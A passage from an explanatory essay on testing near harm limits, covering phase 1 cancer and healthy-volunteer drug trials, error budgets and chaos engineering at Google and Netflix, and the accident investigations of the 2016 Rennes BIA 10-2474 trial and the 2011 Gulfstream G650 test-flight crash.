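| Small-molecule targeted drugs | 21% | 23% | 24% | 34% |

About one patient in five was in the lowest-dose group and one in ten in the highest, so serious underdosing was about twice as common as serious overdosing. The complaint about low doses is much stronger for antibodies than for small-molecule drugs. Of the 209 antibody patients in the lowest-dose group, 11 responded, but about 49 would have responded at the rate seen near the recommended dose. For small-molecule drugs, 32 of 155 responded, and the same calculation gives only 37.

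However, these comparisons aren't randomised. Investigators often add patients at a dose that looks promising, and may pick those whose tumours are most likely to respond. Most of the trials also didn't report toxicity for individual patients, so the table can't show how much harm accompanied the extra responses.

In *The Effects of Novel Design Strategies on the Risks and Benefits*, Koyfman and Gross reviewed phase 1 trials and found that toxicity affecting the blood was more common with aggressive dose escalation, at 17% compared with 10%, but the response rate was no higher. As a group, patients in the more aggressive trials took on extra risk without any visible benefit to themselves.

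This is less surprising given how few experimental drugs work. Suppose a drug does nothing at its starting dose, while at its maximum tolerated dose 5% of patients respond and 25% have a dose-limiting toxicity. Moving 100 patients straight to the higher dose would bring five responses and 25 serious toxicities. Some patients with no other treatment left would accept those odds. But often the drug doesn't work at all. In that case they suffer the toxicity, and only later patients benefit, because they are spared a useless drug.

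Raising doses more aggressively is easiest to defend when there is good evidence that low doses don't work and that doctors can reverse the likely side effects. Finding the right dose sooner is a weaker reason on its own, since most of the patients who take the risk won't live long enough to benefit from the result.

### Consent

Patients can agree to take a risk for others only if they understand that they are doing so. Critics of phase 1 trials have long worried that patients mistake an experiment for a treatment likely to help them, an error called the *therapeutic misconception*. Markman (2008) replied in *Further evidence of clinical benefit associated with participation* that the critics relied on old response rates of 5% or 6% and that newer figures were far more favourable.

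Both sides can find support in the later reviews because the average covers such different trials. Hoping for a response from a new combination may be realistic for a patient with bladder cancer, but the average response rate of 18% would be badly misleading for a patient with pancreatic cancer. The third person in a trial also needs a different estimate from the thirtieth, because their doses may differ. Even an accurate response rate isn't a measure of the chance of living longer, since tumours can shrink without any gain in survival.

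Parents usually decide whether a child joins a trial. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* reviewed 170 trials with 4,604 children. About 28% of those with blood cancers responded to treatment, but only 3% of those with solid tumours did. About 2% of the children died from side effects, well above the rates in the adult reviews, although differences in the cancers and in how researchers counted deaths may explain part of the gap.

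### Healthy volunteers

Healthy people who test drugs can't gain any medical benefit. In *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, Fisher, Monahan and Walker (2019) interviewed 178 of them. The volunteers weighed the type of drug, its dose, its possible long-term effects, the payment and how much they trusted the clinic.

Underdosing doesn't harm healthy volunteers, so the argument that patients deserve an active dose doesn't apply to them. Investigators increase the dose only to gain information. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* even says that healthy-volunteer trials aim to induce harm, because side effects are the data investigators need. Most of the harm is mild and brief, though a few trials have ended in disaster.

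*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* notes that these studies can also help to establish a starting dose for some cancer drugs, which lets patients skip some of the least useful doses and begin closer to one that might work. Investigators don't use healthy volunteers for cancer drugs that damage DNA.

Many volunteers join one trial after another, and researchers know little about the combined risk. If each trial had a 0.1% chance of causing lasting injury, a person who joined 20 would have about a 2% chance of one. Ethics committees usually assess one study at a time, so every trial could stay within its limit without anyone deciding whether the total risk was acceptable.

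## Online services that budget for failure

Engineers who run large online services decide in advance how many requests may fail in a month or a quarter. They keep a running total of harm, measured in failed requests, whereas ethics committees assess one drug trial at a time. While some of the allowance is left, the engineers may use it to test changes on real users.

### How an error budget works

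A *service level objective* is a target for a measurable quantity, such as the share of requests that succeed. Google's *Service Level Objectives* distinguishes it from a service level agreement, a contract under which the company might owe customers a rebate for missing the target. An error budget is the number of failures the objective permits. In Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), an invented mobile game with an objective of 99.9% and 1,000,000 requests in four weeks has an error budget of 1,000 failed requests.

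Product managers set the objective, and an automatic monitoring system measures how well the service does. Google suggests weighing the value of better service against its cost. If a service earns $1 million, raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in about $900, so the improvement isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that. This calculation leaves out the harm that failed requests cause users. Google also lets a team that has trouble releasing new features loosen its objective. Because the people who benefit from allowing more failures can change the limit, it protects users less than a limit set by an outsider would.

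While budget remains, developers may release new versions. *Striving for Imperfection* (Alvidrez, 2015) describes how this practice began with AdSense, Google's system for placing advertisements on other companies' websites. By 2009 AdSense was consistently beating its target, and the engineers decided they could take more risks. They built a group of servers that handled 1% of the traffic and installed new code there every day. If it broke, they moved the traffic elsewhere.

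A small trial group limits the harm but slows learning. In Thurgood's game, a fault that breaks one request in 1,000 would cause about 36 failures a day if everyone had the new version. With 1% of the traffic, it would cause about one failure every three days, which engineers could easily overlook. Roth (2015), in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, lists the size and length of such trials among the things that developers and operators used to argue about. The budget gives them a common rule. When the budget is nearly used up, developers themselves have a reason to test more, because another failure could delay their next release.

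Some uses of the budget don't help anyone learn. Alvidrez also suggests using it to run a service with less spare hardware or to send engineers fewer alerts. Users then put up with more failures so that the company saves money or its engineers get more sleep.

### From the first alert to a freeze

Engineers need to know quickly when a service is using up its budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget within an hour or 5% within six hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10% in three days. For a service with a 99.9% objective, steady traffic and no earlier errors, these rules give the following times.

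| Share of requests that fail | Time until the budget is gone | First alert | Budget used by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 15 days | Ticket after 1.5 days | 10% |
| 1% | 3 days | Page after 3.6 hours | 5% |
| 100% | 43 minutes | Page after 52 seconds | 2% |

Alerts can't protect a very strict objective. At 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected the data. If a change is released to only 1% of users first and fails for all of them, it takes 43 minutes to use up the budget.

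Under Thurgood's policy, the team must investigate and fix the underlying cause of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, which is 200 errors in the game. Once the budget is gone, the team stops all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. If its own code or procedures caused the problem, it must also work on reliability. If the cause was, for example, a company-wide network failure, it may keep developing features but can't release them yet. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

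The freeze makes sense because changes cause about 70% of outages, according to Thurgood. But the policy always looks back over the previous four weeks, so one outage with 1,500 errors would block ordinary releases for about four weeks. Under the quarterly budget that Roth describes, the same kind of outage would block them for most of the quarter if it came in the first week, but only for a few days if it came in the last week.

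### Google's planned Chubby outages

Google's engineers have also used up a budget by causing failures on purpose. Their Chubby system helps other programs coordinate, for example by letting several copies of a database agree on which one is in charge. Most data centres have their own Chubby installation, but there is also a global one, with five copies in widely separated parts of the world.

Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, found that programmers tended to treat Chubby as if it were always available. One team built a system in which hundreds of machines began a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new master copy. The switch took 14 seconds in one typical installation. A sample of installations had 61 outages in a combined 700 days of operation, but 52 lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to affect most programs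 much.

Google first tried milder remedies. Chubby's engineers reviewed other teams' plans and supplied software that shielded programs from short outages. After each real outage, they also looked for ways to make programs less sensitive to the next one.

These measures evidently weren't enough for the global installation. Google explains that it failed so rarely that teams kept building services that couldn't work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways the public noticed. The engineers therefore decided that global Chubby should meet its objective without greatly exceeding it. If real failures had not brought availability below the target in a quarter, they took the system down themselves.

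The planned outages revealed services' mistaken dependencies on Chubby soon after teams added them. A team could then fix one recent mistake instead of discovering years of accumulated mistakes in a real emergency. Google doesn't report how long the outages lasted, how many bad dependencies they exposed or how many users noticed, so nobody can compare the harm the outages caused with the harm they prevented.

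The planned outages mainly harmed the teams whose services broke, and presumably some of their users. An outage within Chubby's budget can also exceed another service's budget. If Chubby's objective were 99.99%, it could be down for 13 minutes in a quarter. A service with an objective of 99.999% may fail for only 1.3 minutes, so if it stopped whenever Chubby did, one planned outage could use ten times its quarterly budget. The harm can also continue after Chubby is turned back on, as the system with the long recovery shows.

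Google had published an objective below 100% for Chubby, which in effect warned these teams that it might fail. The planned outages worked better because teams go by how a service actually behaves. This differs from the usual reason for testing near a limit, because the engineers already knew that Chubby could fail and wanted other people to find out what would happen when it did. The account comes from the first edition of Google's book, published about ten years before the completely rewritten *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), so the practice may have changed.

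### Faults injected into Netflix's live service

*Chaos engineering* is the practice of deliberately causing faults, often in a live system, to find out whether the rest of the system still works. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix does this. One example is the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. People should still be able to watch videos if that service fails. To check, the system makes every request to the service fail for a randomly selected 1% of users and uses another 1% as a control group. Each group has its own small set of servers, so engineers can compare server health as well as the number of videos that start successfully.

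In one experiment, the engineers added about 0.9 seconds of delay to a type of internal request. Netflix's software had a fallback for slow replies, such as showing popular films instead of personal recommendations. But each waiting request occupied one of a limited number of *threads*, the slots in which a program does its work. With the default of ten threads and 0.9 seconds per request, a server can handle only about 11 such requests a second, compared with 200 if each takes 0.05 seconds. In the experiment, the threads filled up and the software rejected further requests. For a while it used the fallback for every request, including those that might have succeeded. The remedy was to make the software give up on slow requests sooner.

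Netflix runs these experiments only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are there to respond, and limits them to a combined 5% of the traffic in any region. The system counts successful and failed video starts every second and automatically stops an experiment if the harm to customers is excessive. This takes under five minutes, according to *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix* (Hochstein, 2018). The engineers had to make the automatic stop less sensitive to errors because a single malfunctioning device could produce enough of them to trigger it.

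Injecting a fault for only 1% of users doesn't guarantee that only those users will be affected. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter on chaos engineering, reports that some experiments meant for a small percentage of users set off cascading failures that reached more people, and had to be stopped in an emergency.

A successful experiment can also give false reassurance. Basiri and colleagues showed that Netflix could cope when a particular service returned errors. In a later incident, that service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them, a kind of failure the team's tool hadn't imitated.

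To plan experiments automatically, they collected the settings of many services in one place, which was enough to reveal inconsistent time limits without causing any faults. In one example, a program would give up after 1 second on a request that could take up to 4 seconds. The automatic planner skips any experiment it expects to harm customers, for instance because a service has no fallback, so it mostly tests protections that engineers already believe work.

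Evidence that chaos engineering prevents outages comes mainly from practitioners' accounts. Basiri and colleagues report "several cases" of faults found, but don't compare outages before and after or say how many viewers were affected. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 pieces of practitioners' writing, 32 of which came from the websites of companies that sell products. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025) measured which tools software projects use and which faults they inject, but not whether the projects became more reliable. Google's engineers also give plausible reasons for using error budgets, but don't compare similar services with and without them.

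### Why failed requests suit a budget

A failure budget is more reasonable for a website than for a drug trial. Requests are so frequent that engineers can measure a failure rate of 0.1% within hours, whereas a dose-finding trial may have only 24 patients. Engineers often learn of a serious failure within a minute, while doctors may have to watch a patient for weeks. Most failed requests also do little harm. Home internet connections and mobile networks fail too, and Google puts the usual error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, so users may not notice a few more errors. They can often try again, and engineers can restore the previous version of the software.

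The budget works badly when one of these conditions is missing. For example, a service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9% objective is allowed only seven failed requests in 30 days. A single failure uses 14% of the budget, even though it may not indicate a real problem, so Google suggests adding artificial requests or monitoring several small services together. Artificial requests can hide a fault that affects only real users, and combined monitoring can hide the complete failure of one small service.

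Irreversible losses are a more basic problem for error budgets. Burrows recorded that Chubby lost data six times in a few dozen years of combined operation. Two of those losses came from operators' mistakes during upgrades meant to prevent software from losing data. Such a loss would barely change a count of failed requests. In an article published by USENIX, Google engineers write that error budgets suited their earlier web services, but that some of today's products have "error budgets of zero" for losses that must never occur. A budget of zero leaves no room for experiments that risk such a loss, so for these products the engineers now use safety analysis that looks at how the parts of a system interact.

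### When a few users get all the failures

A budget shared by all users can hide serious harm to a few. Suppose 10,000 people each make 100 requests in four weeks. If ten of them can't use the service at all, the service has 1,000 errors in a million requests and exactly meets its 99.9% objective. The total would be the same if 1,000 people each had to reload a page once.

In *Meaningful Availability*, Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) describe a similar problem in Google's office applications, such as Gmail and Drive. In one large group of users, the most active 1% produced 62% of all requests, so the overall success rate mostly reflected their experience. People may also stop trying during an outage, which makes it look smaller than it is. Monthly averages hide long interruptions too. Drive and the messaging service Hangouts had the same monthly score, but Drive had many short failures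 and Hangouts had one bad period of about four hours.

Hauer and colleagues measure availability by counting each user's time after a successful request as working time and after a failed one as downtime, in both cases until the user's next request. They then add up the minutes for all users, so someone who makes 1,000 times as many requests as another user no longer counts 1,000 times as much. To find concentrated outages, they also look for the worst minute, the worst hour and so on within each month.

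The new measure solves only part of the problem. In the example with 10,000 people, it would still be 99.9% if everyone were active for the same amount of time. It also ignores any gap of more than 30 minutes between a Gmail user's requests, so a person whose hourly requests all fail adds no downtime.

Separate figures for different groups would help more. Hauer and colleagues already keep them for large customers, which is how they found one with over 100,000 users and an unusually low success rate. The cause was an outside program that kept repeating failed requests for a handful of people. But smaller groups provide less data. If a group makes only 1,000 requests in four weeks, a 99.9% target allows it one error, and a second could be bad luck.

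Netflix has the same difficulty with rare devices. If an experiment stopped every television of an uncommon brand from playing videos, the total number of video starts would hardly change, so the problem would be hard to detect. The engineers could include more of these televisions in their experiments, but that would expose a larger share of their owners to the faults. Basiri and colleagues have been reluctant to do this, so owners of rare devices remain the least well protected.

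## Accident investigations where testers misjudged the limit

People who test drugs or aircraft often have only an estimate of where serious harm begins, whereas an engineer who runs a website can count failed requests to see how much of the error budget is left. The estimates were wrong in a French drug trial in 2016 and an American test flight in 2011, and people died in both.

### The Rennes drug trial

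The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474 mainly as a possible treatment for nerve pain. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. In July 2015 Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, began giving the drug to healthy volunteers. Twelve experts appointed by the French medicines agency (ANSM) later examined the trial in the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016).

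In the first part of the trial, volunteers took a single dose of 0.25 to 100 mg. In the second, groups of eight were to take a capsule every day for ten days, six getting the drug and two a placebo.

| Daily dose | Increase over previous dose | Multiple of the dose that blocks almost all FAAH (5 mg) | Total per volunteer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 mg | | 0.5 | 25 mg | No serious effects |
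| 5 mg | 2 times | 1 | 50 mg | No serious effects |
| 10 mg | 2 times | 2 | 100 mg | Two volunteers had brief episodes of blurred vision |
| 20 mg | 2 times | 4 | 200 mg | No serious effects |
| 50 mg | 2.5 times | 10 | 250–300 mg | One died, four others had neurological symptoms |
| 100 mg | 2 times | 20 | 1,000 mg planned | Never given |

The 50 mg group started on 6 January 2016. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition. At eight the next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose without waiting for the results of the sick volunteer's brain scan. It apparently didn't suspect the drug at first, but gave no further doses after that morning. The first volunteer was brain-dead three days after the symptoms began. Four of the other five also fell ill, and two of them still had problems with coordination or memory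 when they left hospital.

The trial's highest permitted dose was 100 mg, close to the 96 mg that the committee itself calculated from the doses animals had tolerated. The protocol also required the trial to stop if four of the eight volunteers in a group reacted severely. Only six of the eight took the drug, so four could be two thirds of those exposed. Both the 50 mg dose and the sixth capsule were therefore within the declared limits.

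The true limit for repeated doses was between 20 and 50 mg a day. Six people had taken 100 mg once without serious effects, so the committee suspected that the drug built up in the brain. The timing fits this explanation. On the fifth day at 50 mg, each volunteer's total dose passed 200 mg, the most anyone had taken before, and the first of them fell ill that evening.

The committee found that the trial had followed the existing rules but complained of "the supremacy of rules over common sense and scientific logic". It had no mandate to judge whether ANSM, the agency that had set up the committee, should have authorised the trial.

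### What a higher dose could still teach

Researchers would have expected from the animal data to need 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely in humans. In the trial, about 5 mg was enough, and 0.25 mg blocked roughly half. The committee argued that raising the dose above 5 mg could not increase the intended effect but made the drug more likely to bind to other enzymes in the brain.

Testing higher doses could still show how far above a useful dose people could safely go, which matters because some patients take too much of a drug or clear it slowly. But the 20 mg group had already tolerated four times the blocking dose. The committee called testing 100 mg "absolutely excessive". It accepted that nobody could have known this when the trial began, but thought the investigators should have revised the plan as human data came in, as others had done with similar drugs. The committee doesn't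 say when the investigators received the enzyme measurements, so we can't tell how clear the warning was by 6 January.

The drug also didn't look very promising. In a test on mice, it reduced a pain score by at most 41%, compared with 76% for gabapentin, an existing drug. Bial left the gabapentin result out of the chart in its brochure for investigators. Bernard Bégaud, the committee's chairman, said a drug should at least have a chance of being useful before it is tested on people (Medical Xpress, 2016).

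The committee thought that the large step from 20 to 50 mg had probably contributed significantly to the accident. But if the injuries depended on the total dose, a smaller step might only have delayed them. At 40 mg a day, the volunteers would have passed a total of 250 mg on the seventh day instead of reaching it on the fifth.

Pausing before the 50 mg group started would have been more useful. Biotrial chose that dose using blood measurements from the 10 mg group because the 20 mg results weren't ready. At 20 mg, the amount of drug in the blood was already rising faster than the dose, so waiting for those results would have given the investigators a reason to go more slowly.

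Starting one volunteer several days before the others would probably have protected most of the group. In the single-dose part, one person took the drug and another took a placebo before the remaining six started, but in the repeated-dose part everyone started together. Stopping on the morning of 11 January would at least have spared five people another dose, although they had already taken as much as the volunteer who died.

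A simulator couldn't have predicted brain damage from a mechanism nobody knew about, but laboratory tests might have given a hint. BIA 10-2474 inhibited other enzymes at only 50 to 100 times the concentration needed to inhibit FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar Pfizer drug. Bial had tested BIA 10-2474 on only three other members of FAAH's enzyme family, which has around 300.

### The 2017 guideline

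The European Medicines Agency (EMA) revised its guideline on first trials in humans because of the accident, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis' summary, *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017). ANSM's committee noted that the old version's advice on raising doses was little more than to proceed with caution, considering the risks found in earlier studies.

In its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), EMA asks companies to use results from the trial when they decide whether to continue dosing, when to start the next part and which doses to give. Companies should also justify the highest planned exposure scientifically and show that their animal studies are relevant to humans, for example by comparing the drug's potency in animals and humans. The agency's announcement, *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017),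 adds that the guideline covers when to stop a study and how side effects should affect dose increases. Had these rules, which took effect in February 2018, applied to the Rennes trial, the enzyme measurements should have led the investigators to reconsider the 100 mg maximum.

### The Gulfstream test flight

On 2 April 2011, a test crew in Roswell, New Mexico, was practising take-offs in the Gulfstream G650, a new business jet, with one engine reduced to idle as if it had failed. As the aircraft left the ground, the right wing *stalled*, meaning it met the air at too steep an angle and lost lift. The wingtip hit the runway, the aircraft slid into a concrete structure, and the two pilots and two engineers on board died in the fire. According to NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the US investigators' report, Gulfstream had set the target speed too low and had overestimated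 the angle at which the wing would stall near the ground.

The target was for the *take-off safety speed*, which an aircraft with a failed engine must reach by the time it is 35 feet up. Regulations require this speed to be at least 1.13 times the stall speed. Gulfstream made this minimum its target because a lower speed requires less runway, and it had guaranteed that the G650 could take off within about 6,000 feet. The company worked out the speeds with a method from an earlier aircraft and didn't check them against its own test data.

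In all 11 earlier take-offs that day, the aircraft was 4 to 12 knots above its target speed at 35 feet, so the pilots tried raising the nose sooner and pausing less on the way up. A wing needs a steeper angle to carry the same weight at a lower speed, so these attempts brought the aircraft closer to a stall. The target for the last take-off was 135 knots, which Gulfstream recalculated as 150 after the accident.

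The other error concerned the *angle of attack*, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Wings stall at a smaller angle near the ground than high above it, and Gulfstream underestimated the difference.

| On the accident flight | Angle of attack |
| --- | --- |
| Actual stall near the ground | 11.2° |
| Stall warning, at the setting used until March 2011 | 11.6° |
| Stall warning, as set for the flight | 12.3° |
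| Predicted stall near the ground | 13.1° |
| Stall well above the ground | 14.7° |

The pilots therefore got no warning before the wing stalled. Gulfstream had raised the warning threshold in March because the alarm kept interrupting tests, but the alarm would have come too late even at the old setting.

### Two earlier rolls

The same wing had stalled during take-off twice before. In November 2010 the aircraft suddenly rolled to the right, and the test team concluded that the pilot had raised the nose too far. They repeated the test immediately. When it happened again in March 2011, the pilots initially thought that the aircraft had stalled. The engineer leading the tests was also worried about a stall, but he noted that the angle had reached only 11.5° and that no stall was expected below 13°. He and a senior pilot trusted that prediction, which was too high, and decided that the aircraft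 had slipped sideways because a stabilising system was switched off.

The final take-off was also safe by Gulfstream's figures, but the wing stalled almost two degrees below the predicted angle. It is less clear whether the crew followed their own procedure. The lead engineer had told them to abandon a take-off if the nose rose to 11° in the initial phase, but he didn't specify when that phase ended, and the limit wasn't in the written test instructions. The NTSB concluded that the team had exceeded the limit. Gulfstream had classified the test as high-risk, but its list of hazards didn't include a stall close to the ground.

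Pausing to analyse either roll could have prevented the accident. The investigators found that the data from those two flights were enough to work out the real stall angle. Gulfstream had analysed similar rolls in two earlier aircraft programmes, so it was reasonable to expect the same here.

Gulfstream had a simulator that could have shown that the target speed was out of reach. The project's test pilot considered it too unrealistic for checking take-off speeds, but the investigators thought it was probably good enough. The simulator alone might not have revealed the stall, because a simulated wing stalls at whatever angle the programmers set. After the accident, engineers found the stall by comparing the simulated forces with those recorded in flight, which they could also have done after the March roll.

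Small steps protected the crew less than one might expect. Two take-offs before the accident, the nose briefly stopped rising at about 11°, which probably prevented a stall. The crew could not see how close they had come to stalling, and considered that take-off an improvement because it was nearer to the target speed. Starting at a much higher speed and gradually lowering it would have been safer only if someone had compared the measured angles with a correct limit after each run.

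Gulfstream therefore learned little from the fatal flight that it couldn't have learned from its earlier tests. The company said it could still meet the 6,000-foot guarantee with higher speeds, a gentler take-off technique and 5% more thrust. The aircraft was certified in September 2012.

### How pressure moves work toward the limit

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offers an explanation of how organisations get into such situations. He pictures their work inside three boundaries. The organisation loses too much money if the work crosses the first, its staff have too much to do if it crosses the second, and the work is unsafe if it crosses the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary, even if nobody has decided to take more risk.

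People notice the costs and the workload every day, but they may not see the safety boundary until someone crosses it. If a shortcut causes no harm, people get used to it and may later take another. Several layers of protection can make this worse, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen therefore recommends making the boundary visible and letting people practise coping near it, rather than only telling them to follow the rules. A realistic simulator can serve this purpose. The G650 had an instrument to show the pilots how close they were to a stall, but it was set to the wrong limit, like a SafeOpt certificate based on a wrong assumption.

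Much of the Gulfstream case fits this account. The company wanted certification by the third quarter of 2011. Two days before the accident, US regulators wrote that its schedule was too aggressive. One director told investigators that managers avoided extending deadlines because people would then slow down. The NTSB found that schedule pressure had probably contributed to several errors. Gulfstream denied that the pressure was a factor, but conceded that its ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions.

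The Rennes trial fits less well because the investigators planned the doses in advance rather than drifting toward them. Choosing the 50 mg dose before the 20 mg results were ready saved time, but ANSM's committee presents no evidence that deadlines or costs motivated the choice.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation of an organisation under pressure to improve its performance. The simulation reproduced the drift that Rasmussen described. Because it was based on his theory, this is evidence that the theory is consistent, but not that real organisations usually behave this way.

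### What accident reports leave out

We can't use accident reports to estimate how often testing near a limit ends badly, because investigations start after something has gone wrong. One of the 90 people who took BIA 10-2474 died. That rate, about 1%, is higher than the treatment-related death rates in the large reviews of cancer trials, but we are looking at this trial only because of that death. According to a legal summary by Sideri, the EMA considers harm to participants in first-in-human trials very rare. Other trials may also have gone well past the dose that blocks an enzyme without hurting anyone or prompting an investigation. The same selection makes Rasmussen's theory look stronger than it is, because companies that work under similar pressure without an accident are seldom investigated in such detail.

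Hindsight also makes the evidence hard to interpret. ANSM's committee warned that animals given very high doses develop so many kinds of damage that, after an accident, someone will probably find one that resembles the victims' injuries. A few rodents and monkeys did have damage to the brain or brainstem, but the committee didn't think this should have stopped the trial. The blurred vision at 10 mg is similarly hard to interpret, because it looks like a warning now but nobody reported it at 20 mg.

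Gulfstream's chief flight test engineer told investigators that the second-to-last take-off gave a "fairly obvious" sign that the target speed was too low, because the aircraft left the ground only one knot below the speed it was supposed to have at 35 feet. Yet some of that morning's planned speeds were also only one knot apart, and nobody had noticed. Rasmussen's theory gives another reason for caution. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, which summarises his paper, points out that people rarely follow rules to the letter, so investigators who look for a broken rule after an accident will usually find one.

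A fairer test is whether the people involved fell short of a standard that already existed. The US Naval Test Pilot School's manual told testers to stop after an unexpected result until they could explain it, so the criticism of Gulfstream's response to the two rolls doesn't depend on hindsight. For the Rennes trial, the best comparison is with earlier trials of similar drugs, where investigators adjusted their plans as data came in.

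Records of near misses would help show how often testers come close to an accident. Gulfstream had no formal system for reporting such events during test flights, and several senior managers, including the vice president in charge of the G650, told the NTSB that they hadn't been informed of either roll.
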